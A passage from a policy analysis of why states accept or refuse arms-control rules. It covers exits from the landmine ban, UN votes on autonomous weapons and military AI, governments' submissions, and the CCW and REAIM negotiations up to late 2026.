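The acceptance condition also applies to this case, even though Russia never joined the treaty and so could not cheat on it. For its neighbours, p was the chance that Russia would attack them while they had no mines and it had the largest stockpile in the world. Russia was already outside the treaty when the five joined, so its absence alone can't explain why they left. But their estimate of p rose after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war may also have raised their estimate of L by showing how well minefields can slow an army. Under the inequality, a higher p or L makes a state more likely to refuse, which is consistent with their decision to leave.

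Verification could not have kept these states in the mine ban treaty. Inspectors have no access to Russia, which hasn't joined, and its use of mines was already known. Even the best inspection scheme would likewise fail to protect Russia's neighbours under a military AI treaty without Russia, which voted against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Article 19 of the mine-ban treaty forbids reservations, which are exceptions that a state declares for itself when it joins. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines along their borders only if fighting breaks out. They might have been willing to keep the ban on exports and peacetime use, but they had to accept all of the treaty's duties or none. A wartime exception might have kept them in. But it would also have allowed mines in war, when armies use most of them, which is why the treaty's supporters wanted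 a ban without exceptions.

Under Article 20, a state that wants to leave must explain its reasons in full and then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute, that this rule helps explain the timing of the five exits, because the governments could see that Ukraine was unable to leave and so left while they were still at peace. The inequality describes a single decision and leaves out this kind of reasoning. A rule that locks states in during a war stops them from abandoning it when they are most tempted to, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early.

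Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005 and has laid anti-personnel mines since the invasion. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The text doesn't provide for suspension, so Ukraine relied on a general principle of treaty law that applies when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Its foreign ministry said nobody could have foreseen such a war when Ukraine joined. Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain, because the treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. Other members could challenge Ukraine in court, but they would first have to show that the treaty lets members act against breaches that don't harm them directly.

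### Whether the mines are worth it

Critics of the five governments mostly accept that Russia is dangerous, but they dispute what a country loses by giving up these mines. One critic quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) said the mines have "limited military utility but devastating humanitarian consequences". In terms of the inequality, this means that L is small and b is large, because a state that lays mines on its own soil endangers its own citizens for years. Ukraine is now the most heavily mined country in the world. Mines that switch themselves off after a set time reduce this danger, but some fail to switch off.

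Delval and Rogers counter this view with the experience of the war. After its defeats in 2022, Russia built a fortified line more than 800 km long in southern Ukraine, with dense minefields in front of trenches and obstacles. The line played a large part in stopping Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Minefields slow an attacker even if he has clearing equipment, and they push his troops towards places where artillery can reach them.

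This is good evidence for mines in general but much weaker evidence for leaving the treaty, because Delval and Rogers discuss all landmines together, including the anti-vehicle mines that the five states could have laid without leaving. Anti-personnel mines add something by making it dangerous for soldiers to clear a path on foot, but the Russian line doesn't show how much. Delval and Rogers also see the announcements themselves as a way to deter Russia. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from showing resolve and doesn't depend on how well the mines work.

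At least some of the plans are practical. Latvia is now allowed to buy, make and use anti-personnel mines (Report.az's *Latvia withdraws from convention banning anti-personnel mines*), and Lithuania planned to start producing them with Finland in early 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2025). Poland has to start from nothing because it had destroyed its entire stockpile by 2016 (Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*).

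Critics also argue that leaving the treaty does harm beyond the countries that leave. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, describes the exits as an erosion of a 30-year global norm. If respected democracies drop a humanitarian rule once they feel threatened, other governments can more easily do the same. So far the damage looks limited. About 97% of the members have stayed, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the General Assembly backed the treaty on 1 December 2025 by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed and 19 abstentions. But a government gives up nothing by casting such a vote, and a better test would be whether a member facing a new threat follows the five that left.

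Other threatened states stayed in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia; Romania and Moldova, which border Ukraine; and Japan, which has North Korea, China and Russia as neighbours. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, where mines would be less useful than on the plains of Lithuania, so its L may be lower. Moral commitment is at least as plausible an explanation, since Norway hosted the conference where states agreed the treaty's text. Norway, Finland and the Baltic states are all in NATO, so alliance membership can't explain their different choices.

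The alliance makes the withdrawals awkward, though. Canada leads NATO's forces in Latvia and remains in the treaty, which forbids its soldiers to use the mines or help others do so. The Canadian government said it regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and threatening behaviour towards other neighbours.

The mine ban suggests that a hostile neighbour makes a state more likely to refuse a rule but does not guarantee refusal. All five states that left the ban border Russia, and they left after the threat from Russia grew, citing it as their reason. But other threatened states made the opposite choice.

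### Votes on autonomous weapons

UN votes on autonomous weapons offer a second test. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. Its disarmament committee votes on the text in the autumn and the full Assembly usually votes again in December, so each resolution has two vote counts.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, after a committee vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*; Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine were among those that abstained. Countries near Russia may have abstained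 because they thought they might need these weapons, but their votes alone are not enough to establish that motive.

The votes before and after 2024 fit this explanation badly. None of the six opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it, according to the United Nations summary of the committee vote, although the war in Ukraine was well into its second year. In November 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted in favour. Poland abstained again, and Ukraine does not appear in the United Nations record of the committee vote. The threat from Russia had not receded by then, and the three Baltic states were weeks from leaving the mine ban because of it. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, did not abstain in any of the three years.

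Changes in the resolutions' text may explain more. The 2023 resolution requested governments' views and a report. The 2024 resolution also called for informal consultations at the UN in 2025, which created a second forum alongside the long-running talks in Geneva. The 2025 resolution only encouraged further exchanges and urged states to complete the work in Geneva. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, criticizes the 2025 resolution for mandating no new consultations. Four of the six states abstained only in 2024, when the resolution set up the second forum. This timing doesn't prove why they abstained, and it doesn't explain Poland's second abstention.

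The threat explanation does better in the committee's separate votes on parts of the 2025 resolution. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on the paragraphs about a legally binding instrument and future negotiations. Japan and South Korea, which both face North Korea, also abstained on future negotiations. The acceptance condition would predict this combination, because supporting a non-binding resolution carries almost no risk, while L becomes relevant once a binding treaty is in sight. But Estonia and Finland voted for all these paragraphs, and Poland supported the one on future negotiations although it abstained on the resolution as a whole.

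| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Assembly vote | States near Russia that abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | Not compared here | None |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Poland |

The votes of two larger countries are also hard to explain by threat. The United States did not oppose the resolution or abstain on it in 2024, but voted against it in 2025 alongside Russia and North Korea. Its security environment had hardly changed in between, but a new president had taken office in January 2025. India moved in the opposite direction, voting against the resolution in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025, six months after its armed conflict with Pakistan. Even then, it abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, so its support did not extend to a treaty.

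In 2026 the number of states in favour rose by seven to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear from the total alone whether Poland or Ukraine was among them, and the rise may be partly due to which delegations were present.

These resolutions don't limit any state's weapons, so votes on them are a better test of a government's willingness to talk than of its willingness to accept limits. A draft treaty would be a harder test. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the parties to the Geneva talks now aim to develop rules by 2028. Until governments have a draft to consider, an abstention may reflect fear of a rival, a preference for one forum over another, or a change of government at home. Better verification would help only with the fear of a rival.

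## What do governments ask for when they cite these differences?

In early 2025, 31 governments explained their views on military AI in writing, after the UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions on uses other than autonomous weapons. The UN disarmament office wrote to every member state on 12 February and published the replies that arrived by 11 April. None of them came from the United States, the heaviest known user of AI targeting, or from sub-Saharan Africa, which has many of the countries with the least money and staff to govern military AI.

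Peru repeated the Blueprint's clause almost word for word. Other governments referred to only part of it, such as national capacities or levels of development, and some reached similar conclusions without mentioning the differences. In their replies, governments made four main requests: help and a voice in the talks, room for national judgement, delay, and restraint by stronger states.

If a government would make the same request in a world where all states were equally advanced and equally safe, the differences between states are not its real reason. The request may still be sensible, but citing those differences does not strengthen the case for it.

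### Help and a voice

Indonesia, like Peru, wanted capacity-building for developing countries and a bigger part for them in the talks. It told the UN Secretary-General that legal frameworks must reflect the interests of all states, "irrespective of their level of AI development", and that every state should have an equal voice in writing them. It said that developing countries have trouble governing AI as well as acquiring it, and warned that this gap would undermine global rules. Its requests included training, joint research and technology transfer.

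The request for help passes the test, since equally advanced states would not need it. Indonesia's warning also gives richer states a selfish reason to pay for that help, because a rule on testing is worth less to everyone if many of its parties can't test. In the acceptance condition, help lowers the cost of compliance, c, for the state that receives it and may raise the gain from the rule, b, for the others.

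But "help" can mean teaching lawyers to review weapons, which doesn't increase an army's firepower, or handing over a targeting system, which does. Egypt asked for capacity-building that includes technology transfer and preserves developing countries' right to benefit from military AI, and it opposed "discriminatory" export controls. Chile and South Korea wanted controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", though Chile added that these should not limit fair access to AI outside the military. The two positions conflict when someone has to decide which buyers are irresponsible. A government that receives a targeting system as aid may learn a lot about governing such systems, but its neighbour faces a new threat. A state's early stage is therefore a much better reason to help it oversee military AI than to help it acquire more.

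A request for an equal voice would make sense even if all states were equally advanced, because any state that has to obey a rule has a claim to help write it. Singapore, for example, has the expertise to follow a technical negotiation, and in 2021 it announced its own principles for military AI, under which systems should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. It still asked for an inclusive UN process because it considers multilateral institutions critical to the survival of small states.

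Capability still matters, because a delegation without specialists can't contribute much to discussions. El Salvador wrote that countries in Latin America and the Caribbean lag behind developed ones in technology and training, and need to work out national positions before they can take an active part.

Iran asked that the digital divide not become an "AI divide" and rejected double standards. It also wanted the UN to decide on rules by consensus, which would give Iran a veto. Russia also favours consensus, so a low level of development doesn't explain that wish. Iran's objection to double standards could count against some differentiated obligations. The objection would apply to a treaty that let today's leaders keep systems that latecomers could never acquire, but Iran might accept longer deadlines for poorer states.

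### Room for national judgement

India asked that any rules "respect national jurisdiction and competence, as well as relevant national capacities". It also wanted states to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Russia told the UN Secretary-General that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control over weapons, and that direct control need not be the only option.

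Unlike India's reference to capacities, Russia's argument does not depend on differences between states. Russia considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing grounds for new limits on AI-based weapons, an argument it could make even if every state had identical forces.

Different capacities can justify different methods of controlling an AI-based weapon. Russia listed eight, including limits on the types of target and on the time and area of operation, tests in realistic conditions, and the ability to switch the weapon off. A small navy with no secure satellite link to its patrol drones could confine each drone to a few square kilometres of sea for an hour, after checking that no civilian ships are there. A richer navy could patrol a larger area and have an operator watch the video. Both might meet the same standard, for example that a weapon attacks only the kind of target its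 commander intended.

National judgement causes more trouble when states share no such standard. Russia rejected "meaningful human control" and similar terms because it thinks they generally have no legal bearing and politicize the talks. It proposed that, at minimum, a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. Under that wording, the upper-level system could be another computer, although Russia also wrote that humans always remain responsible for decisions to use force.

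If governments have full discretion over how they comply, each can define compliance as whatever it already does. Complying then takes almost no effort, but the agreement also loses most of its benefit, because a state gains little from a promise that changes nobody's behaviour. Verification suffers too, since inspectors can't find a breach of a standard that each state sets for itself.

The United Kingdom offered a better basis for flexibility, writing that the nature of human involvement will vary with the capability, the operational environment and the context of use. Under that approach, two armies using the same drone in the same city would have to take the same care, whatever their budgets. China took a position in between, calling for "tiered and categorized management" of military AI and for domestic rules that fit each country's conditions. It did not explain whether the tiers would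 apply to systems, uses or states.

### Delay

South Korea made the fullest case for delaying binding rules. It told the UN Secretary-General that such rules would be premature until states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is, and that talks should proceed incrementally. South Korea borders a hostile nuclear power, but the reason it gave was that the world is still in the early stages of understanding what military AI means for peace and security. That reason would apply equally if all states had the same capabilities and faced the same threats.

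South Korea's condition may never be met, because any one state can delay negotiations indefinitely if they require prior consensus on what "responsible" means. Russia called the concept of "responsible" use highly controversial and considered even non-binding principles premature. Iran wanted to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application" in any future text. Mexico would speak of responsibility only if states linked it to legality and accountability.

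El Salvador also started from the speed of technical change and recommended a similar first step, based on responsible behaviour. But it described this step as a foundation for binding commitments, which it called the ultimate goal. The two governments could work together for several years before their disagreement mattered. A government that wants a pause can name the rule it expects at the end, as El Salvador did, to show that it isn't simply refusing.

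Argentina opposed "general or premature regulations" that would limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technologies. This request depends more on the differences between states. Argentina also warned of entrenching technological asymmetries, and a ban on further development could entrench them if the leading states kept what they had already built. Argentina did not make this link explicit, but it is the best argument for waiting to regulate that a state behind in military AI could make.

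However, waiting can also entrench the leaders, because they keep building in the meantime. The argument also applies only to rules that stop development. A duty to test systems before use would make catching up more expensive but would not prevent any state from doing it. Argentina itself did not oppose every early rule, since it wanted states to guarantee significant human control.

Israel asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" and suggested possible steps such as legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of the uses with the gravest consequences, and appropriate care by the people who develop and operate the systems. Israel had recently endorsed the US-led Political Declaration, which contains similar commitments. Its incremental approach therefore meant measures that states could take immediately, without a treaty.

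Lithuania tied its view on restrictions to the security environment, writing that states should avoid excessive ones, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". This is close to the acceptance condition, put in diplomatic language. Lithuania sees a high risk, p, that a rival will exploit its restraint, a worry it would not have if all states were equally safe. But its argument supports reciprocity more than delay, because a rule that took effect only after certain rivals had joined would meet its objection and ten more years of talks would not.

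Other threatened states did not ask for more time. Ukraine claimed the right to use military AI in self-defence against Russia but made no demand about when rules should come. One danger it listed was the hasty use of underdeveloped AI in weapons, which could kill more civilians if the software misidentified targets. Finland considered international principles or regulations fundamental, provided that states could still develop lawful defences. It also observed that a technological edge can compensate for smaller numbers, which helps explain why a small country beside Russia would want to keep that freedom.

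### Restraint by stronger states

China asked all countries, "especially the major Powers", not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI or undermine the legitimate security interests of others. The request fits the security dilemma and covers China's own forces as well as those of the United States, but it is hard to apply. China did not define absolute superiority or set a limit that would show when either country had gone too far, and almost any government can describe its own programme as defensive.

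Pakistan told the UN Secretary-General that AI used in surveillance could give a government false confidence that it can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side having weapons that would survive such an attack. If one side believes its software has located nearly all of the other's weapons, it may be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other side may fear this and fire before it loses its weapons, even if the software was wrong.

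Pakistan wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to consider three kinds of measures:

- a commitment to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems or to target those systems
- limits on deploying AI capabilities that could start pre-emptive strikes.

Pakistan praised the Conference for bringing all militarily significant states together "on an equal footing" and working by consensus. The phrase refers to procedure, not to equal arsenals. Consensus lets a weaker state block rules that go against its interests, but stronger states can do the same, so Pakistan would need the agreement of the governments it hopes to restrain.

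Pakistan's reply of 9 April 2025 cited an unequal balance of power but proposed the same rules for every state. It did not name India, which used AI-assisted targeting in the conflict a month later. Identical rules would still affect the two countries differently, because a ban on using AI to attack nuclear command systems would restrict the more capable side more.

### Weaker states that want stronger law

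Several states that are behind in military AI asked the UN Secretary-General for stronger law, while South Korea and Russia, which are further ahead, resisted new binding rules. This suggests that being behind is not a reason for weaker law, since the states that are behind would probably have asked for it if it were.

| Government | Position on new binding rules |
|---|---|
| El Salvador | Wants regulation urgently, with binding instruments as the ultimate goal |
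| Serbia | Wants mandatory legal and ethical frameworks |
| Iran | Prefers binding arrangements to political ones |
| Egypt | Wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that work without human control |
| Mexico | Wants urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons |
| Pakistan | Wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons |
| South Korea | Considers binding rules premature |
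| Russia | Sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions |

The table mixes demands about autonomous weapons with demands about other military uses of AI. Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan made theirs about autonomous weapons, although the UN had asked mainly about other uses. The first six states are also behind in different ways. Iran, for instance, has a large drone industry, and El Salvador has nothing comparable.

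The acceptance condition is one possible explanation for the pattern. A state that has none of the banned weapons gives up little by accepting a ban, and the ban restrains armed forces that the state could never match. The same government would find a duty to run expensive tests less attractive. The replies are therefore good evidence that weaker states want limits on weapons, but they offer less evidence about whether those states would accept demanding technical duties.

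Some of the support for binding law may also involve little commitment. Iran wants binding law but insists on consensus, so any major military power could block it. Iran also wrote that it is premature to assert that existing international law, including IHL, fully applies to AI. A government with that view may favour new law partly because it would rather not be bound by existing law.

Even so, the replies weaken the argument that a low stage of integration justifies weaker law. A government that cites the least equipped countries when it asks for lighter rules can't assume they agree. El Salvador asked for both help and binding rules in the same reply, and the two requests are compatible.

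Egypt also observed that governments' threat perceptions and priorities had diverged in the existing initiatives. Unusually, it took this as a reason to bring governments together in a single UN process. It wanted states to concentrate there on offensive systems and target selection, and to spend less time on logistics. This would set priorities according to how military AI is used, without dividing states into categories.

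### The votes on military AI

The General Assembly resolution that requested these replies was its first on military AI. It passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a second resolution in 2025, and the disarmament committee adopted it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

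The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing the one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation called the 2025 resolution a risky first step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

A state's stage of development explains little about these five votes. The United States has some of the most advanced military AI and Burundi is one of the world's poorest countries, yet both voted no. The US position changed with the presidency, as it did on autonomous weapons. The United States objected to global governance as such, so a promise to respect different stages and security environments would not have resolved its objection.

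Israel's vote is harder to reconcile with what it had written. In April 2025 it told the UN Secretary-General that it had supported the 2024 resolution and saw value in inclusive multilateral discussions. Later that year it voted against a resolution that convened one. The 2024 resolution requested views and a report, and its successor went further by also calling a meeting where states would consider next steps. But three days of informal talks is still a very incremental step. Either Israel wanted even smaller steps than its reply suggested, or other considerations, perhaps including its ties to the United States, mattered more.

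The UN Secretary-General recommended that states take concrete steps towards a dedicated process on military AI. Singapore was favourable to an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Russia opposed any additional forum and wanted to continue in the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations but doesn't negotiate treaties. The Assembly chose a three-day meeting, which was less than the Secretary-General had hoped for. It gave states a place to talk but left open whether they would ever negotiate.

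The resolution imposed no limits, which helps to explain its large majority. Governments that wanted to wait could vote for it, as could those that wanted binding rules and saw it as a beginning. South Korea, one of the two states that wrote it, thought binding rules were premature.

### The exchanges in Geneva

The meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026. The first session was meant to give delegates a shared baseline, according to the agenda (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Experts then described how armed forces use AI, including the US use of Maven in Iran. The United States stayed away, so the other delegations could discuss Maven but not question the government that runs it.

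Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that they reached no consensus and that Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. This outcome was roughly what one would have expected from their written replies a year earlier.

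India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", a principle that applies to every state. He also called for fair access to AI for developing countries and warned against technological divides, NDTV reports. In 2025, India had also mentioned access and asked that rules respect national capacities. Fair access would help a country that depends on foreign suppliers for AI computing, and rules that respect national capacities would give it more freedom in how it uses the resulting AI.

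South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to give the Assembly's disarmament committee a written factual summary of the exchanges. In October 2026, the committee's third resolution on military AI received 171 votes, eight more than the second had received in committee.

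The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss institute that trains diplomats and officers, saw the June meeting as a possible start for a permanent forum that would replace some of the existing initiatives. But it warns in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the number of those initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make norms together will stand in the way. States would also have to settle whether the forum decides by consensus, as Iran and Pakistan prefer, or by majority vote. Under consensus, Russia alone could block a binding rule. States could adopt one by majority vote without Russia or the United States, but neither country would have to join it.

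## What happened when states negotiated one set of rules for all?

Governments have tried three times to write the same rules for all states. In the CCW they have worked towards a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, at the REAIM summits they have issued voluntary principles, and through the Political Declaration they have endorsed commitments launched by the United States. None of these efforts has produced a binding rule, and the latest REAIM text drew far fewer signatures than the two before it. Much of the resistance came from advanced military powers. If differences between states were the main cause, most of it should have come from the least equipped or most threatened governments.

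### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties, which add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons in 1995, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents.

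The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. A state that dislikes a protocol could let it pass and not join, but it may still want to block it, because a ban supported by a hundred countries makes a weapon harder to export and awkward for allies to use. India has asked that any framework avoid "stigmatization" of new technologies, which a treaty could cause even for states that don't join.

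Many parties want a two-tier treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander can't anticipate or limit, and restrict the rest. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal as long as the crew limited where and for how long it could fire by itself.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, records that the group's Dutch chair called this wording a carefully crafted formula. Supporters of a treaty could treat the result as a first draft and opponents as guidance.

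### The agreed elements

One phrase in the talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", deliberately left room for circumstances. The chair circulated a paper on it in 2025, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. "Context" most obviously refers to the circumstances of the attack. A commander may need little control over a gun that fires at missiles above an empty sea, but much more over a drone that searches for vehicles in a town. The phrase doesn't set a lower standard for a poor country or one with a hostile neighbour, although a government that wanted leeway could try to read it that way.

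The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt.

The report describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and the timing. According to 日本時事新聞, armies are to operate these weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Each state would judge for itself what is suitable and feasible.

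Several governments objected to what the group had removed to reach consensus, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Ireland regretted the removal of language on predictability, reliability and traceability, and on legal reviews of weapons after they are modified. Without such reviews, an army could approve a drone once and then replace its targeting software every month. Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the report restated general principles of IHL without turning them into operational guidance.

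These omissions help explain why even Russia and the United States accepted the report. A state risks little by agreeing to a text that mostly restates its existing duties and has no legal force, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept new limits.

### What governments wanted next

At the preparatory meeting, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the forms of human control "left up to states". It had already praised the CCW in a working paper (Russian Federation, 2024) for balancing humanitarian concerns and national security through consensus. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the CCW the "only optimal" platform and objects to a parallel track in New York, where the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote.

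The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It listed the review of modified systems among the topics that needed more time. Ireland had wanted the report to cover this subject, among others.

India's statement came closest to the Blueprint's clause about security environments. Its ambassador said that states inhabit "different security realities" and that talks on an instrument should therefore take everyone's concerns into account. India also wanted enough time for further deliberation and opposed a parallel set of rules elsewhere. It did not name a rule that its own security environment made unacceptable, or ask for different duties. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records that, in the previous day's general debate, China also mentioned different security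 concerns and asked delegates to consider the "diversity of regions and countries".

South Africa drew the opposite conclusion from the same differences. It valued the CCW for bringing together states with diverse security interests and technological capabilities, argued that rising tensions were a reason to negotiate, and asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Algeria had made a similar call on behalf of the African parties a week earlier, so these governments wanted a common instrument despite their limited military AI capability.

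Norway borders Russia and also wanted negotiations to begin. It said the negotiations should aim for a binding instrument as well as practical guidelines, and that negotiators could settle the outstanding issues as they went. Norway had helped Brazil and Ireland draft a statement in favour of negotiations, and 47 states supported the statement. A similar statement a year earlier had 42 supporters, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

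The position of Russia's other neighbours is less clear from the meeting. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland let the European Union speak for them in the general debate, and it promised to build on the report but did not say whether the next text should be binding.

South Korea, Japan and Singapore were more cautious than Norway out of concern about their rivals and other military powers. South Korea wanted all major states in the process, and Singapore said that a treaty would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out. But waiting for every major power lets any one of them block a treaty, even for reasons unrelated to security.

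### The Seventh Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with rival proposals for the group's next mandate. The United States had argued in a working paper that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology changed, that states could apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, with more than twice as many meeting days in 2027. The table, based on the comparison by 日本時事新聞, includes a later compromise proposal.

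| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A text whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

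The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late, with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, but the mandate does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts will examine how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states to comply and whether the law needs to be developed further. They will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This recommendation also requires consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

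JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both views have some basis, since the new mandate covers an instrument itself and the previous one covered only its elements, but the parties postponed the question that divides them most.

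Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. JURIST describes the 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The campaign's director put the number of opponents worldwide at about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

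The parties also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference. The CCW had struggled with procedure for years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. One long-running dispute is over whether campaign groups and other observers may speak. In September, Russia had accepted their participation only if they made no accusations against states. The conference documents don't identify who blocked the agenda in November, but a dispute over observers has little to do with how far any state has integrated AI into its military.

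The consensus rule is less absolute than it seems. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). If all 98 governments were willing, they could open negotiations despite Russian and US objections. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they agreed by consensus, so objectors could claim a veto over adoption. Panama and Palestine raised Article 8 in September, but most supporters of a treaty preferred to seek a mandate that everyone could accept.

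### The REAIM summits

At the REAIM summits, a government could decline to endorse a text but couldn't stop others from endorsing it, and the texts were voluntary. The summits therefore show how much support common principles can attract without a consensus rule.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Russia |
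| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 at the summit, 63 later | Russia, China |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | Russia, China, United States |

The Call to Action was short and general, and China and the United States endorsed it. Israel attended but did not endorse it. The hosts had not invited Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so its absence does not show how it would have judged the text.

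The Blueprint was more detailed and called for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it and gave no detailed public explanation. The nuclear passage may have been one reason, since it went further than President Xi's agreement with President Biden two months later, which did not mention the systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons.

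Endorsements fell by more than 40% between the Seoul summit and the 2026 summit in A Coruña. Lower attendance explains only a small part of the fall. About two thirds of the more than 90 governments represented in Seoul endorsed the Blueprint. For 2026, Ermert reports 35 endorsements out of 80 governments, or about 44%. That count was taken at the summit, though, and governments can add their names later, as two did after Seoul.

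Delegates in A Coruña said that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the hesitancy more generally as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear being held back while their adversaries are not. This is close to the security dilemma, but it doesn't explain why South Korea and Ukraine, two of the most threatened participants, signed the text while the United States did not.

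There is no sign that the Blueprint's clause on differences, which recognized states' security environments, won over a major power. China endorsed the Call to Action, which lacked the clause, but not the Blueprint, which had it. South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the Pathways after the clause had been dropped. Three summits are too few to show that the clause had no effect, especially since much else changed between them.

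### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration at the 2023 summit in The Hague and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it make ten commitments, which are the same for all of them. They cover most of a system's life:

- Before use, armed forces should carry out legal reviews, reduce unintended bias, define what each system is for and test it rigorously.
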